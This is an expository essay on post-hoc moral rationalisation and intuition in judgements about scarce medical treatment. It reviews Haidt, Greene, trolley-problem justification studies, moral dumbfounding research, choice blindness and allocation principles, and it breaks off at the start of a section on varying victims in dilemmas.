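# Moral intuitions and after-the-fact reasons in judgements about who should be rescued or treated

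## Intuition, reasons and rationalisation: the basic ideas

Post-hoc rationalisation means explaining a judgement by a consideration that did not cause it, while sincerely believing that it did. This sincerity distinguishes it from lying. Moral psychologists disagree about how common such rationalisation is. The disagreement matters in practice when a judgement decides who lives, as when hospitals run short of donor organs or intensive-care beds, or health services run short of vaccine in an epidemic. People who have to choose in such cases often know their answer almost at once and find a reason for it a moment later. Anyone who wants to turn that answer into a policy has little to go on but the stated reason.

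Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and two patients who will die tonight without it. One is a woman of 34 with two children, and the other is a man of 71 who lives alone. Their doctors think each has about the same chance of surviving on the ventilator. The hospital has a triage committee, which decides whom to treat first, or at all, when it cannot treat everyone. One member hears the two cases and immediately thinks the woman should get the ventilator. When a colleague asks why, he says she is more likely to survive.

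The patient's age, the children, or a photograph in the file may have caused the committee member's verdict. He says that her chance of survival caused it, but that is a claim about his own mind, and he may be wrong. What would justify giving her the machine is a separate, ethical question, which would remain even if he had said nothing.

Philosophers make similar distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which count in favour of an act, from motivating reasons, which the person acts on, and from explanatory reasons, which explain what the person did. In one of its examples, a corrupt Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to have it, but she acts because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Her policy may still be right. Likewise, a principle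 of treating the youngest first might justify the hospital committee member's verdict even though he never mentioned it.

A false reason can still be a person's real motive, as the entry's second example shows. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful, though she has not. Similarly, if the committee member misread the file and thought the woman had better odds, that belief may well have produced his verdict. In that case he made a factual error but did not rationalise. To tell error from rationalisation, we need to know what he would have decided had he read the file correctly.

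### Haidt's model and the view it opposed

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known case that people mostly find reasons for their moral judgements after making them. His paper *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) argued against a tradition he called rationalist, whose central figure was Lawrence Kohlberg. Kohlberg interviewed people about their answers to moral dilemmas. In the most famous one, a man named Heinz must decide whether to break into a druggist's shop and steal a drug that may save his dying wife. From the answers, Kohlberg built a sequence of six levels. Children start by judging acts by the consequences for themselves, and move towards general principles as they learn to see situations from other people's positions. Kohlberg accepted that feelings could enter into a judgement, but he thought people decided by reasoning, which he took to be a conscious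 process carried on in ordinary moral language. If Kohlberg was right, the committee member weighed the patients' claims before judging, and the reasons he gives his colleague are decent evidence of that weighing.

Haidt reversed the order. A moral intuition, in his sense, is a moral verdict that comes to mind quickly, with a feeling of approval or disapproval, and without awareness of the steps that led to it. Moral reasoning is conscious work on information about people in order to reach a judgement, and at least some of its steps are open to view. (He did not mean emotion as against thought. He counted both intuition and reasoning as kinds of cognition.) His "social intuitionist model" joins the two by six links:

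1. Intuitive judgement: the verdict simply appears, without effort.
2. Post-hoc reasoning: after judging, the person searches for arguments that support the verdict. This takes effort and can feel like looking inward.
3. Reasoned persuasion: the person puts those arguments to someone else. Haidt's hypothesis is that when they succeed they do so by setting off a new intuition in the listener, and that logical force has little to do with it.
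4. Social persuasion: the bare knowledge that friends or allies have judged a certain way shifts a person's own judgement, with no argument at all.
5. Reasoned judgement: the person reasons to a conclusion that overrides the intuition. Haidt expected this to be rare and to happen mostly where the intuition is weak and the person has mental capacity to spare. Even then the old intuition may live on underneath.
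6. Private reflection: thinking a case over calls up a second intuition that contradicts the one before it, most often because the person has imagined being somebody else in the story. The stronger feeling may then win, or the person may apply a rule to choose between them.

In Haidt's model, people's arguments can change one another's judgements, and the last two links allow a person to change his own mind alone. The model is therefore sometimes misdescribed as claiming that moral reasoning does nothing, when Haidt denied only that private reasoning often changes a person's mind. He compared the ordinary reasoner to a lawyer building a case for a client, whereas Kohlberg had in mind something more like a judge. Haidt thought people might reason honestly if they had enough time and capacity, wanted to be accurate, had no earlier verdict to defend, and had no relationships or cherished beliefs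 at stake. A committee that works from anonymous files might meet several of these conditions, while a doctor at the bedside with the family watching would meet few.

Researchers in the rationalist tradition had found that people's moral judgements go together with their supporting beliefs. For instance, people who think that life begins at conception generally oppose abortion. The researchers took the belief to have caused the judgement, but Haidt pointed out that the correlation would look the same if the judgement had caused the belief. He argued that people lack access to the process behind a quick verdict, so when an interviewer asks for a reason, they draw on a stock of respectable ones that their culture supplies. Young children show how this could work. They say that hitting is wrong because you get punished for it, but they also say that hitting is wrong when nobody punishes it,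 so their judgement doesn't depend on the punishment.

Haidt's 2001 paper established less than its title suggests, and he was open about this. He presented his model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact, and much of his evidence came from research on attitudes, first impressions and persuasion. Some of the evidence on moral judgement came from moral dumbfounding, in which people hold to a moral judgement while admitting that they have no reason for it, but the stories used concerned incest and other taboos, which are very different from decisions about who gets a ventilator. His claim was also purely descriptive. He did not say that people ought to follow their intuitions, and he cited work by the psychologist Jonathan Baron on the bad and sometimes disastrous results of doing so in public policy and public health.

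### Greene's two processes

The psychologist Joshua Greene gave reasoning a larger regular role. His dual-process account grew out of brain-imaging work published in 2001 on sacrificial dilemmas, cases in which harming one person would save several others. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think it acceptable to throw a switch that diverts the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, but wrong to push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it, though the numbers are the same. Greene argues that the thought of pushing a man to his death triggers a fast emotional response, which drives the deontological judgement, the one that follows a duty or prohibition even when breaking it would give a better outcome. He attributes the consequentialist judgement, which favours the option with the best overall outcome, to slower, more deliberate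 reasoning about harms and benefits. On this account, people who refuse to push are more likely to be rationalising than people who cite the number of lives saved, because the latter may really have reached their judgement by comparing the numbers.

The evidence for this division is mixed. If slow reasoning produces consequentialist answers, hurrying people should make those answers less common. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, list experiments in which time pressure reduced such answers, increased them or made no difference. They then varied what people thought about instead of how long they had to think.

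In their first experiment, 165 Americans judged 48 dilemmas. Half were told to go with their gut. The other half were told to think of reasons that would justify each answer, and knew they would have to explain some of their answers. In the usual trolley dilemma, the answer that saves more lives also breaks a moral norm and requires action. To separate these factors, the researchers varied whether acting did more good than harm and whether a norm forbade or demanded the act. The two groups did not differ on the conventional score. But when the researchers measured the factors separately, people who thought about reasons paid more attention to moral norms, and this difference held up in two further experiments. Attention to consequences did not reliably change.

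That result is a problem for Greene, since reflection here strengthened the kind of response that he attributes to emotion. It is also a problem for the view that reasons are only ever afterthoughts, because an afterthought could not have affected the answers. But the participants were told to find their reasons before answering, so the experiment doesn't show how often people do so unprompted. Timing seems to matter a good deal. Ng and colleagues contrast their findings with a series of studies by Stanley and colleagues, in which people who decided first and then evaluated reasons for or against their choice rarely changed it.

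### What a study has to show

To demonstrate rationalisation, a study must show that a factor influenced a person's judgement, that the person gave a different reason, and that the reason they gave did not produce the judgement.

In the ventilator case, a researcher could describe the two patients to several hundred people, changing the ages at random and keeping the odds of survival equal. If people choose the younger patient far more often, age influenced their judgement. If many then give survival as their reason, that suggests rationalisation but doesn't establish it, because they may have assumed that younger patients do better whatever the description said. The researcher therefore has to vary the odds as well. If people still choose the younger patient when the older one is plainly more likely to live, and either still cite survival or switch smoothly to another principle, the reason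 they gave did not determine their choice. A study that varies only the ages can show that age influences judgement, which may be well worth knowing, but it can't show rationalisation.

An old experiment that was not about morality comes close to the full pattern. In work from 1966 that Haidt describes, Nisbett and Schachter gave people electric shocks. Some had first taken a dummy pill and been told it would produce symptoms like those of shock. They put up with four times as much current as the others, apparently because they blamed the pill for their pounding hearts. Only a quarter of them said that they had made this connection. The rest had other explanations, and one man thought that building radios as a boy might have got him used to shocks. It may have, but this would not explain the difference between the groups, since there is no reason to think that more of the people who got the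 pill had built radios as boys.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, cite an experiment by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner on college admissions, a moral case in which places are scarce. Some applicants had high test scores and middling school records, and others had the reverse. Participants who had earlier scored high on a measure of racial prejudice tended to rate Black applicants lower. When asked which criterion mattered more, they tended to choose whichever one the Black applicant did worse on. Someone who really decided by test scores would favour them regardless of which applicant scored higher. This is also an instance of motivated moral reasoning, which means choosing or weighing principles to support a conclusion one already prefers.

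The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Ellis propose two questions for spotting rationalisation. Would you have stayed about as confident in your conclusion if the justification you gave had not been available? And would you have found that justification good enough if you had not already favoured the conclusion? They offer these as symptoms rather than a definition, because even a strongly biased person may give up when no half-decent argument turns up, and a habitual rationaliser will sometimes find an excellent one. They add that there is no easy way to measure how common rationalisation is in everyday life. A difference between groups also does not show which members misreported their reasons.

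Writers define rationalisation in somewhat different ways. In an earlier blog post, *A theory of rationalization*, Schwitzgebel (2015) required only that the causes of a belief be very different from the grounds the person comes to accept for it. The 2016 paper also requires a hidden distorting factor, such as self-interest, that has little bearing on whether the belief is true. The looser definition fits the three-part test better, because the test can establish that people misdescribe their reasons without first establishing whether the real cause was a bad one. Cushman (2019), in *Rationalization is rational*, goes further and argues that rationalisation may be useful. He writes that people who have acted concoct the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational and then often adopt them, and that this may serve to transfer information. On a view like his, people could still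 learn something from the reasons they invent.

### Other explanations of a quick verdict

A fast answer followed by a reason is what rationalisation looks like from outside. Other things look like that too.

A person who judges quickly may still have applied the reason they give afterwards. A doctor who has worked for years by the rule that the patient with the best prospects goes first can look at two charts and decide without reciting it. By Haidt's definitions her verdict is an intuition, because she was aware of no steps, but the rule produced it and her explanation is true. The speed of a judgement therefore does little to show whether the stated reason produced it. Swapping the two patients' prognoses on the charts would settle the question. If her verdict switches with them, she was right about her reason.

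The person may also have once learned a reason and since forgotten it. A nurse learns a rule in training, along with a good argument for it, and twenty years later she still feels that the rule is right but has forgotten the argument. Asked to explain her judgement, she gives the first plausible reason she thinks of. That isn't her real reason, but her judgement does derive from a sound argument, which a single laboratory session would never find. Schwitzgebel and Ellis consider such cases grey, and think that whether they count as rationalisation depends on whether some irrelevant factor is behind the person's present preference. That can be very hard to find out. *To kill or not to kill*, a systematic review of measures of high-stakes moral decision-making, describes moral intuition in Haidt's model as partly innate and partly shaped by family, peers and culture. These social influences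 can pass on prejudices as well as good arguments.

The explanation most favourable to intuition is that the person has a skill they cannot put into words. An experienced clinician may sense from a patient's breathing that he is about to get worse, but cite his oxygen reading as the reason. She could meet every part of the test for rationalisation, since the reading did not affect her judgement, but her judgement may still be excellent. Haidt himself described perception and intuition as "generally quite accurate", and he cited research in which making people verbalise what they know intuitively impaired their performance.

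So the test detects faulty self-knowledge, but a person can lack self-knowledge and still judge well. Whether a verdict deserves less trust because of its origin is a separate question, which philosophers discuss under the name "debunking arguments". The appeal to skill is stronger for judgements that can be checked against outcomes. A clinician who predicts which patients will survive finds out whether she was right and can learn from her mistakes over the years, but nothing that happens later will correct her judgement that a mother should come before a man who lives alone. Schwitzgebel and Ellis note that moral positions in general are rarely open to straightforward external correction, and they count this among the reasons to expect rationalisation in moral thinking.

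### The principles people cite

If people do find respectable reasons for their judgements after the fact, it helps to know which reasons are available. Allocation principles, which are general rules for distributing scarce treatment, can supply them. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) set out eight main principles and the attractions and drawbacks of each.

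| Principle | Who gets the treatment | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Whoever wins a random draw | Quick, hard to corrupt, needs little knowledge of the patients | Blind to the difference between gaining 40 years and gaining four months |
| Waiting list | Whoever came first | Doctors need not take one patient off a machine when another arrives | Favours people with money, information and connections |
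| Sickest first | Those with the worst prospects if untreated | Fits the urge to rescue someone in immediate danger | Ignores how much the treatment will help, and who will be as sick later |
| Youngest first | Those who have had the fewest years | Helps people who would otherwise die having lived least | Taken strictly, puts infants ahead of young adults |
| Most lives | Whichever group makes the number saved largest | Every life counts, with no comparing of one against another | Ignores age and the years each person stands to gain |
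| Prognosis | Those who will gain the most years of life | More life is worth having | May add years for people who have already had many |
| Usefulness to others | Those whose work will help others, such as vaccine makers in a pandemic | Can save further lives | Open to abuse, and people disagree about who is useful |
| Reciprocity | Those who have already given or risked something, such as past organ donors | Repays a sacrifice | Can require intrusive inquiries into how people have lived |

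Persad and colleagues thought that none of these was enough on its own. They rejected waiting lists and sickest-first outright, and recommended a system that gives priority to younger people who have not yet had a complete life, and that also uses prognosis, the number of lives saved, lotteries and usefulness. Other ethicists dispute this.

For the study of rationalisation, the number of principles matters as much as how anyone ranks them. If you give the ventilator to the 34-year-old woman, you can cite youngest-first, but you could have justified choosing the man by saying that he was admitted an hour earlier or was sicker. With eight principles available, people can find a presentable reason for nearly any choice between two patients, so the reason they give is weak evidence of how they chose. Clinical language can make this harder to see. People sometimes say that they decided by "medical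 need", as though the facts alone settled the choice, but Persad and colleagues insist that no medical criterion for allocation is free of values. Even when biology determines a patient's chance of surviving a transplant, someone must still judge how much that chance should count against another patient's youth.

Different groups also find different principles respectable. Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016), in *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, asked 1,267 people in Switzerland, including lay people, general practitioners and medical students, to rate the fairness of various principles. For donor organs, 84 per cent of lay people called sickest-first fair and 70 per cent said the same of the waiting list, both of which Persad and colleagues rejected. General practitioners rated prognosis highest, with 80 per cent calling it fair. Both groups thought a lottery very unfair.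 A doctor and a patient's brother who had reached the same verdict through the same unconscious process might therefore explain it quite differently, each using principles that his own group accepts.

There is also little reason to exempt the experts who write the rules. *Malleable Morality*, an article on health policymaking, applies Haidt's model to the moral experts who advise on policy and suggests that their judgements may form in the way he described. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suspect the same of professional philosophers. They argue that academic intelligence and philosophical training do not appear to protect against rationalisation, and that both might make it worse.

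## Experiments on whether people know why they judge as they do

The simplest way to find out what caused a judgement, without relying on people's own explanations, is to compare their judgements of two versions of a story that differ in one feature. Kohlberg did not do this, and neither did Haidt in his best-known interviews, where he watched students run out of reasons without first establishing what had caused their judgements.

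### Principles people use and principles they can state

In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) compared people's verdicts with their stated reasons. They examined whether people followed each of three principles that might guide judgements about harm, and whether they could state it.

- Action: it is worse to do harm than to let the same harm happen.
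- Intention: it is worse to harm someone as a means to a goal than to do the same harm as a side effect that one foresees. Philosophers call this the doctrine of double effect.
- Contact: it is worse to harm someone by touching them than to do the same harm without touching them.

The stories all traded some people's lives against others'. In one, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar. The man's body slows the boxcar, and five people further down the track survive. Three other stories each change one feature of Evan's. Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling, but doesn't. Frank pushes the man with his own hands. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track but also drops a man onto that track, where he dies without helping to save anyone. Comparing Evan with Jeff isolates the effect of action, comparing him with Frank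 isolates contact, and comparing him with Dennis isolates intention. The researchers wrote 18 pairs like this, six for each of these three principles.

Visitors to the team's website rated each act from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The analysis covered 332 people, with an average age of 37, a quarter of whom had studied some moral philosophy. In all 18 pairs the average ratings differed in the direction the principle predicts, though in one pair the difference was too small to rule out chance. The site then showed people pairs they had rated in line with a principle, reminded them which act they had found more permissible, and asked them to justify the difference.

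The researchers counted a justification as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the two stories that could explain the person's ratings, even if it wasn't the difference they had in mind. They sorted 526 justifications, and one answer could fall into several rows of the table.

| What the justification contained | Action pairs | Intention pairs | Contact pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
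| A difference that could explain the ratings | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| A principle that could not explain them | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| An admission of not knowing how to justify them | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| A denial that the two cases differ morally | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| A fact missing from the story, or a claim to have answered by mistake | 10% | 29% | 32% |

How well people know their own reasons depends on the reason. Most could say that doing harm had seemed worse to them than allowing it. They may have worked this out only when asked, and Cushman and colleagues concede that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at proving it. People's ratings also depended on whether the harm was intended, but two thirds of their justifications failed to capture that distinction.

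In the contact cases, many people recognised that touching the victim had affected their judgements, but rejected it as a justification. One wrote that pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man, "but that view is hard to justify now". It would be strange to apply a principle deliberately and reject it a few minutes later. The researchers think it more likely that these people judged by intuition, looked back at their two answers, worked out what must have separated them, and disagreed with it.

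The paired stories satisfy the first part of the three-part test for rationalisation. The other two parts require a stated reason that did not influence the judgement. For the intention pairs, 16 per cent of justifications cited a principle that did not fit the person's own ratings, and 29 per cent relied on an imported fact or a supposed slip. Because these categories overlap, possible rationalisations make up between 29 and 45 per cent of justifications. For the action pairs, the range is 10 to 16 per cent. People who said they had no idea how to justify their answers lacked self-knowledge, but they admitted this and so were not rationalising.

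Some of those slips were surely real. But if people had only been clicking the wrong button, they should have reported it about equally often for every principle. They gave these explanations for 9 per cent of all the pairs they judged for intention and contact, but 5 per cent for action. The excess suggests that people made up some excuses because they could not account for their answers, although on these figures more than half of the excuses could have been true.

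The small gaps between ratings are another reason for caution about the low figure for intention. In five of the six intention pairs, the average gap was half a point or less on the seven-point scale, and individuals varied by much more than that. Some people who rated Dennis's act a point above Evan's probably did so on a whim and had no hidden principle to report. When Cushman and colleagues reran their comparison allowing for the size of the gaps, the differences between the principles remained. This supports the ranking of the three principles, but it doesn't show how many of the people who failed to explain their judgements had followed a principle they were unaware of.

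The following year, members of the same team reported a larger study in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007), drawing on about 5,000 website visitors from 120 countries, most of them English-speaking. In the familiar pair of trolley cases, 89 per cent of those who first read about Denise, who can divert the train, said that she may do so, compared with 11 per cent of those who first read about Frank, who can shove a man off the footbridge. The pattern held for men and women, for every age group, and for people with and without a background in philosophy.

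The researchers then coded the justifications of 597 people who had judged it permissible to turn the train but not to push the man. They set aside 267 who had written nothing or had added assumptions of their own, for instance that a man's body cannot stop a train or that the five would hear it coming. Of the remaining 330, only 30 per cent named a factual difference between the cases. The figure was 41 per cent among people who had read moral philosophy and 27 per cent among those who had not. Some of the rest wrote that it was a gut feeling. Others said that Denise should turn the train because five lives outweigh one, and that Frank should not push because killing is wrong. Each reason sounds reasonable alone, but together they don't explain why saving five lives justifies one act and not the other. A triage committee leaves the same gap if it cites survival odds for one patient and time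 on the waiting list for the next.

The share of people who adequately explained their judgements depends heavily on how the 267 are counted. Someone who honestly assumed that a body could not stop a train had a reason and reported it correctly. Hauser and colleagues suspect that people reach for such assumptions because they cannot account for their judgements. The share is about 17 per cent of the 597 if that was true of all 267, and about 61 per cent if all 267 honestly reported their reasons. The higher figure is too generous because some of the answers were blank.

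Denise and Frank differ in several ways, so the team also used a pair of stories that isolates intention. Ned and Oscar can each save five men by throwing a switch that sends a train onto a side track. On Ned's side track, the heavy object that will slow the train is a man, while on Oscar's a man is standing in front of a heavy object that would slow it anyway. Of the people asked, 56 per cent said Ned may throw the switch and 72 per cent said Oscar may. Few people gave different answers when they read both stories in one sitting, so the team wrote again, on average 20 weeks later, to people who had seen only one story and asked about the other. Of the 207 who replied, 68 permitted Oscar's act and forbade Ned's. After exclusions, 23 justifications remained, and three were sufficient. With so few justifications, the true rate could lie anywhere from 2 to 34 per cent. Some of the 68 may also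 have changed their minds in the months between their two answers.

Hauser and colleagues considered whether people would have done better if given a list of principles. They doubted this would prove much, because a person can recognise a principle that fits a verdict without having used it to reach that verdict. The same problem is central to the debate over moral dumbfounding.

### Moral dumbfounding

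In 2000 Haidt, with Björklund and Murphy, interviewed about 30 students at the University of Virginia. In their most famous story, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, sleep together once while travelling in France. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to repeat it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said at once that this was wrong. An interviewer playing devil's advocate answered each of their reasons, reminding students who mentioned inbreeding that the siblings had used contraception and telling those who mentioned emotional damage that there had been none. Eventually many said something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." Approval rose from 20 per cent at the start to 32 per cent by the end. The other 68 per cent still condemned the act although, in Haidt's view, they had no reasons left to support their judgement.

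This is thin evidence for such influential work. As McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, the study was never published in peer-reviewed form, and until then nobody had directly replicated it. Cushman and colleagues made the more basic objection that the interviewer asked the wrong question. The students may simply have been reacting to the fact that Julie and Mark are siblings, which every student could have named. People may well be unable to say why sex between siblings is wrong, just as they may be unable to say why doing harm is worse than allowing it, but this doesn't show that they misunderstood what they were reacting to.

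In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) argued that the students had good reasons and that the interview had discouraged them from saying so. According to the story, no harm was done, but a reader need not believe it. Royzman and his colleagues asked 24 students to rate the story's assurances from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. The average rating was 83 for the assurance that the siblings kept their secret, 25 for the one that their relationship was undamaged, and 20 for the one that there were no bad consequences for the pair or anyone close to them.

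The team then repeated the interview with 28 other students, 21 of whom disapproved. These students could choose from a menu of reasons about harm and add their own, and on average they picked two from the menu. The interviewer then insisted that nobody had been or would be hurt. None of the 19 students who heard this changed their verdict, but nearly all dropped reasons. By the end, 15 of the 21 had chosen a statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. By Haidt's standards these students were dumbfounded. Yet when the interviewer asked whether they could believe that the episode would have no bad consequences, all 21 said no.

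The interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, and all agreed that they should not have given up their reasons. Most said they had felt pressed to give them up, or had thought the rules required them to assume that no harm was possible. They had even dropped reasons that the interviewer's argument did not address. Ten students had said that incest breaks a moral rule, which would be true whether or not anyone got hurt, and seven of these ended by saying that they had no strong reason.

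In a last study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students three times over a semester, looking for someone who fitted the definition exactly. That person had to condemn the act, believe it was harmless, and hold that breaking a norm for fun is wrong only when it hurts somebody. Fourteen students held both beliefs, and four of them condemned the act anyway. Only one of the four still fitted the definition after follow-up interviews, in which another changed her verdict, another gave up the general principle, and another explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks.

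A person can also accept every word of the story and still have a reason to condemn the act. We condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely, because he might have killed someone. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, suggested that people see Julie and Mark as having also taken a risk that happened to turn out well. In three online samples of 200 to 238 people, those who thought harm was more likely also judged the act more wrong, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.64 across six stories about acts such as incest and cannibalism. Disgust correlated with condemnation about as strongly, and usually more so, so it remains unclear whether the perceived risk or the disgust led people to condemn the acts.

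The researchers ran an experiment with 636 people. Half read about three ways in which the act could have gone badly, such as the contraception failing or the family finding out. The others read about three neutral differences, such as a holiday in Switzerland. The list of dangers raised the average wrongness rating from 4.57 to 5.04 out of 7 for Julie and Mark (who were cousins in this version) and from 6.11 to 6.46 for a woman who eats flesh from a corpse. These small effects show that people respond to risk when someone draws their attention to it, but not that readers think about risk without being prompted. Readers could also have used the list to justify a verdict they had already reached.

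McHugh, McGann and colleagues criticised Royzman's method in *Reasons or Rationalisations* (2020), using an imagined conversation between two bored friends. John suggests a swim, and Pat says it is too much effort. John adds that a surfing competition will have packed the beach anyway, and Pat says "Yeah exactly!" Pat endorses the crowds as a reason, but they had nothing to do with his decision. Similarly, a student who ticks a box saying that incest might do harm has not shown that this was why he condemned it. As further evidence, McHugh's team wanted people to state the reason unprompted and apply it consistently to other cases.

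In three online studies, people judged the case of Julie and Mark and then read counterarguments. They then chose between saying that there was nothing wrong, that it was wrong and they could give a reason, or that it was wrong but they could not think of a reason, which counted as dumbfounding. In the largest study, with 502 people, the rate of dumbfounding depended on which people the researchers set aside as already having a reason.

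| Whom the researchers set aside | People left | Of these, dumbfounded |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 502 | 88 (18%) |
| Anyone who endorsed a principle about harm or about breaking norms (Royzman's rule) | 84 | 9 (11%) |
| Only people who also stated the principle in their own words | 294 | 52 (18%) |
| The same, but a harm principle counted only if the person also applied it to other risky activities | 345 | 69 (20%) |

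The best evidence against Royzman's rule comes from the people who approved. Of the 125 who ended up seeing nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did, 66 had also endorsed a principle that should have led them to condemn it, so their endorsement did not reveal the basis of their judgement. McHugh and colleagues also note that Royzman's count was four in 53 before the follow-up interviews, in which a researcher confronted the students with their inconsistencies. Those interviews were a form of social pressure too, and they lowered the count.

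McHugh's standard looks too strict in places. To test whether people applied the harm principle consistently, McHugh and colleagues asked participants in the 2020 studies whether boxing and contact sports are wrong, and how they would rate two people doing something that might harm either of them. In the second study, with 111 people, only one person stated the principle, endorsed it and condemned all of these. But someone can accept risk between willing boxers and still object to it within a family, and McHugh and colleagues allow that narrower principles about harm may be at work. People who wrote one hurried line in a text box may also have had reasons they left out. Dumbfounding does seem to happen, and Royzman's figure of nearly zero is too low, but it is much rarer than it appeared in Haidt's interviews. In all three of the 2020 studies, fewer than one person in five gave the dumbfounded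 answer, and many more offered reasons.

Dumbfounding is less relevant to rationalisation than people often suppose, because a dumbfounded person ends up giving no reason and so fails the second part of the test. The earlier stage of the interview is more relevant. If a student cites inbreeding, hears about the contraception and condemns the act as firmly as before, then the verdict did not depend on inbreeding alone. Inbreeding may still have been one of several reasons for it, as Royzman's students would say.

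Interfering with the reasoning itself would be a better test, and Haidt and Björklund reported trying this. According to the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, they gave half of the participants in a second study a distracting attention task. Dumbfounding increased, but the verdicts and people's willingness to change them stayed the same, as would be expected if people look for reasons only after judging. But Haidt and Björklund mentioned the result only briefly, and it was not in the original manuscript.

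All of these arguments concern acts that break a taboo but are stipulated to harm nobody. In rescue cases, whoever chooses between two patients leaves one of them to die, which is a reason against either choice. Members of a triage committee can also cite many allocation principles, so they will rarely have to say that they just know. Choices about rescue may therefore produce less dumbfounding and more rationalisation, but the incest studies cannot confirm this, and their percentages do not apply to rescue.

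The study in this dispute that comes closest to rescue is *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), in which participants from China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa judged two stories about taboos and two about saving a life. The latter two were the footbridge case and Kohlberg's story of Heinz and the stolen drug. The footbridge case appeared to produce the most dumbfounding in the Indian and Middle Eastern samples, and cannibalism did in the Chinese one. So people can be at a loss to explain their judgements about killing to save lives, as well as those about incest. McHugh and colleagues think that people learn many of their verdicts by repetition, without discussing them, and so have nothing to say when asked for reasons. The footbridge result also fits Hauser's finding that few people can explain why it is wrong to push the man off the bridge. But these participants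 were judging whether a man may kill, not which of two patients a doctor should treat.

### Choice blindness

In the studies so far, the researcher had to infer what led to a judgement. Another approach is to replace a person's answer with a different one and ask them to explain the new one. Failing to notice the switch is called choice blindness. A group of Swedish researchers had already found it in choices between jams and between teas before Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested for it in moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*.

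Researchers stopped 160 people in a park and gave each a clipboard with a two-page survey of 12 statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated general principles. The others rated statements on issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the state should monitor email to fight terrorism, or whether it is right to shelter migrants whom the government has ordered to leave. Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a thin slip of paper, lightly glued over a second set that said the opposite. When people folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a stickier patch on the back and stayed there. When they turned back to the first page, their original ratings were beside the reversed statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should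 be permitted.

The experimenter asked each person to read aloud three of the statements, two of which had been reversed, and explain their ratings. To prevent misunderstanding, the experimenter also restated the altered view ("so you do agree that..."). People who noticed usually thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale, and corrected their rating. Afterwards the experimenter revealed the trick and gave them another chance to say that something had seemed off, which also counted as noticing.

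Even on this generous count, people noticed slightly less than half of the reversals, and 69 per cent of them missed at least one of the two. They missed reversals even on questions where they had expressed a clear opinion. The missed reversals had moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and people missed almost a third of the reversals where they had marked 1 or 9. People who described their moral convictions as strong noticed no more reversals than anyone else, but those who were politically active noticed more of the changes to current issues.

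The researchers then removed anything that revealed the direction of the rating from transcripts of the explanations, and asked three independent raters to judge what position each speaker was defending. All three agreed that 53 per cent of the participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants tended to argue more strongly when the altered form attributed a stronger view to them. The raters' estimates correlated with the participants' apparent ratings at 0.71 for altered answers and 0.59 for genuine ones.

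This design meets the last part of the three-part test better than any other design here. A person who argues that email surveillance keeps the country safe, having marked the opposite view a few minutes earlier, cannot have based her original rating on that argument. The usual worry that the stated reason may have played some part after all therefore hardly arises. Yet she offers the argument as her reason for the rating, and she seems to mean it, since people who had missed the switch were surprised when they learned of it.

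We can be certain of this only because the experimenter created the gap between judgement and reason. People explaining an answer they never gave have no memory of their reasons for it, so they have to make some up, whereas people explaining an answer they did give may remember theirs. Hall's experiment therefore doesn't measure how often people invent reasons rather than remember them in ordinary life. It does show that a listener can't tell the difference, because the arguments for the false answers were as clear and as well matched to the marks on the page as the arguments for the real ones.

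Some participants may have changed their minds on the spot rather than invented reasons. Most of the issues were two-sided, and a person who has thought about surveillance probably knows arguments for and against it. Reading the reversed statement, with apparent proof that she agreed with it, may have reminded her of the other side's arguments and persuaded her. Hall and colleagues take this possibility seriously and suggest that the results might show a useful openness as well as a weakness.

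They also see a difficulty for Haidt in their findings. The arguments clearly came after the rating, as he would expect, but if a gut feeling produces the judgement, the reversed statement should have felt wrong. About half of the time, participants seem to have felt nothing. Perhaps these opinions involved little feeling to begin with. People may work out a view about state surveillance when asked in a survey, whereas the sight of two patients and one ventilator might produce a reaction they could not mistake for its opposite.

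No participant in the park study had to choose between people. The closest item was about whether an act that might harm the innocent can still be permissible, and a mark on a nine-point scale beside such a statement is easy to forget. A committee member who had just voted to give the ventilator to a 34-year-old woman rather than a 71-year-old man would probably notice if the form said he had chosen the man.

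## Experiments that change who would be saved or sacrificed

Researchers who can't secretly change a participant's answer can instead change the victim in the dilemma. Two groups read the same dilemma, but with a different person in danger. Both groups then judge the act and say which general moral principles they accept. Each participant sees only one version, so nobody knows what has changed or can adjust an answer to fit the other version.

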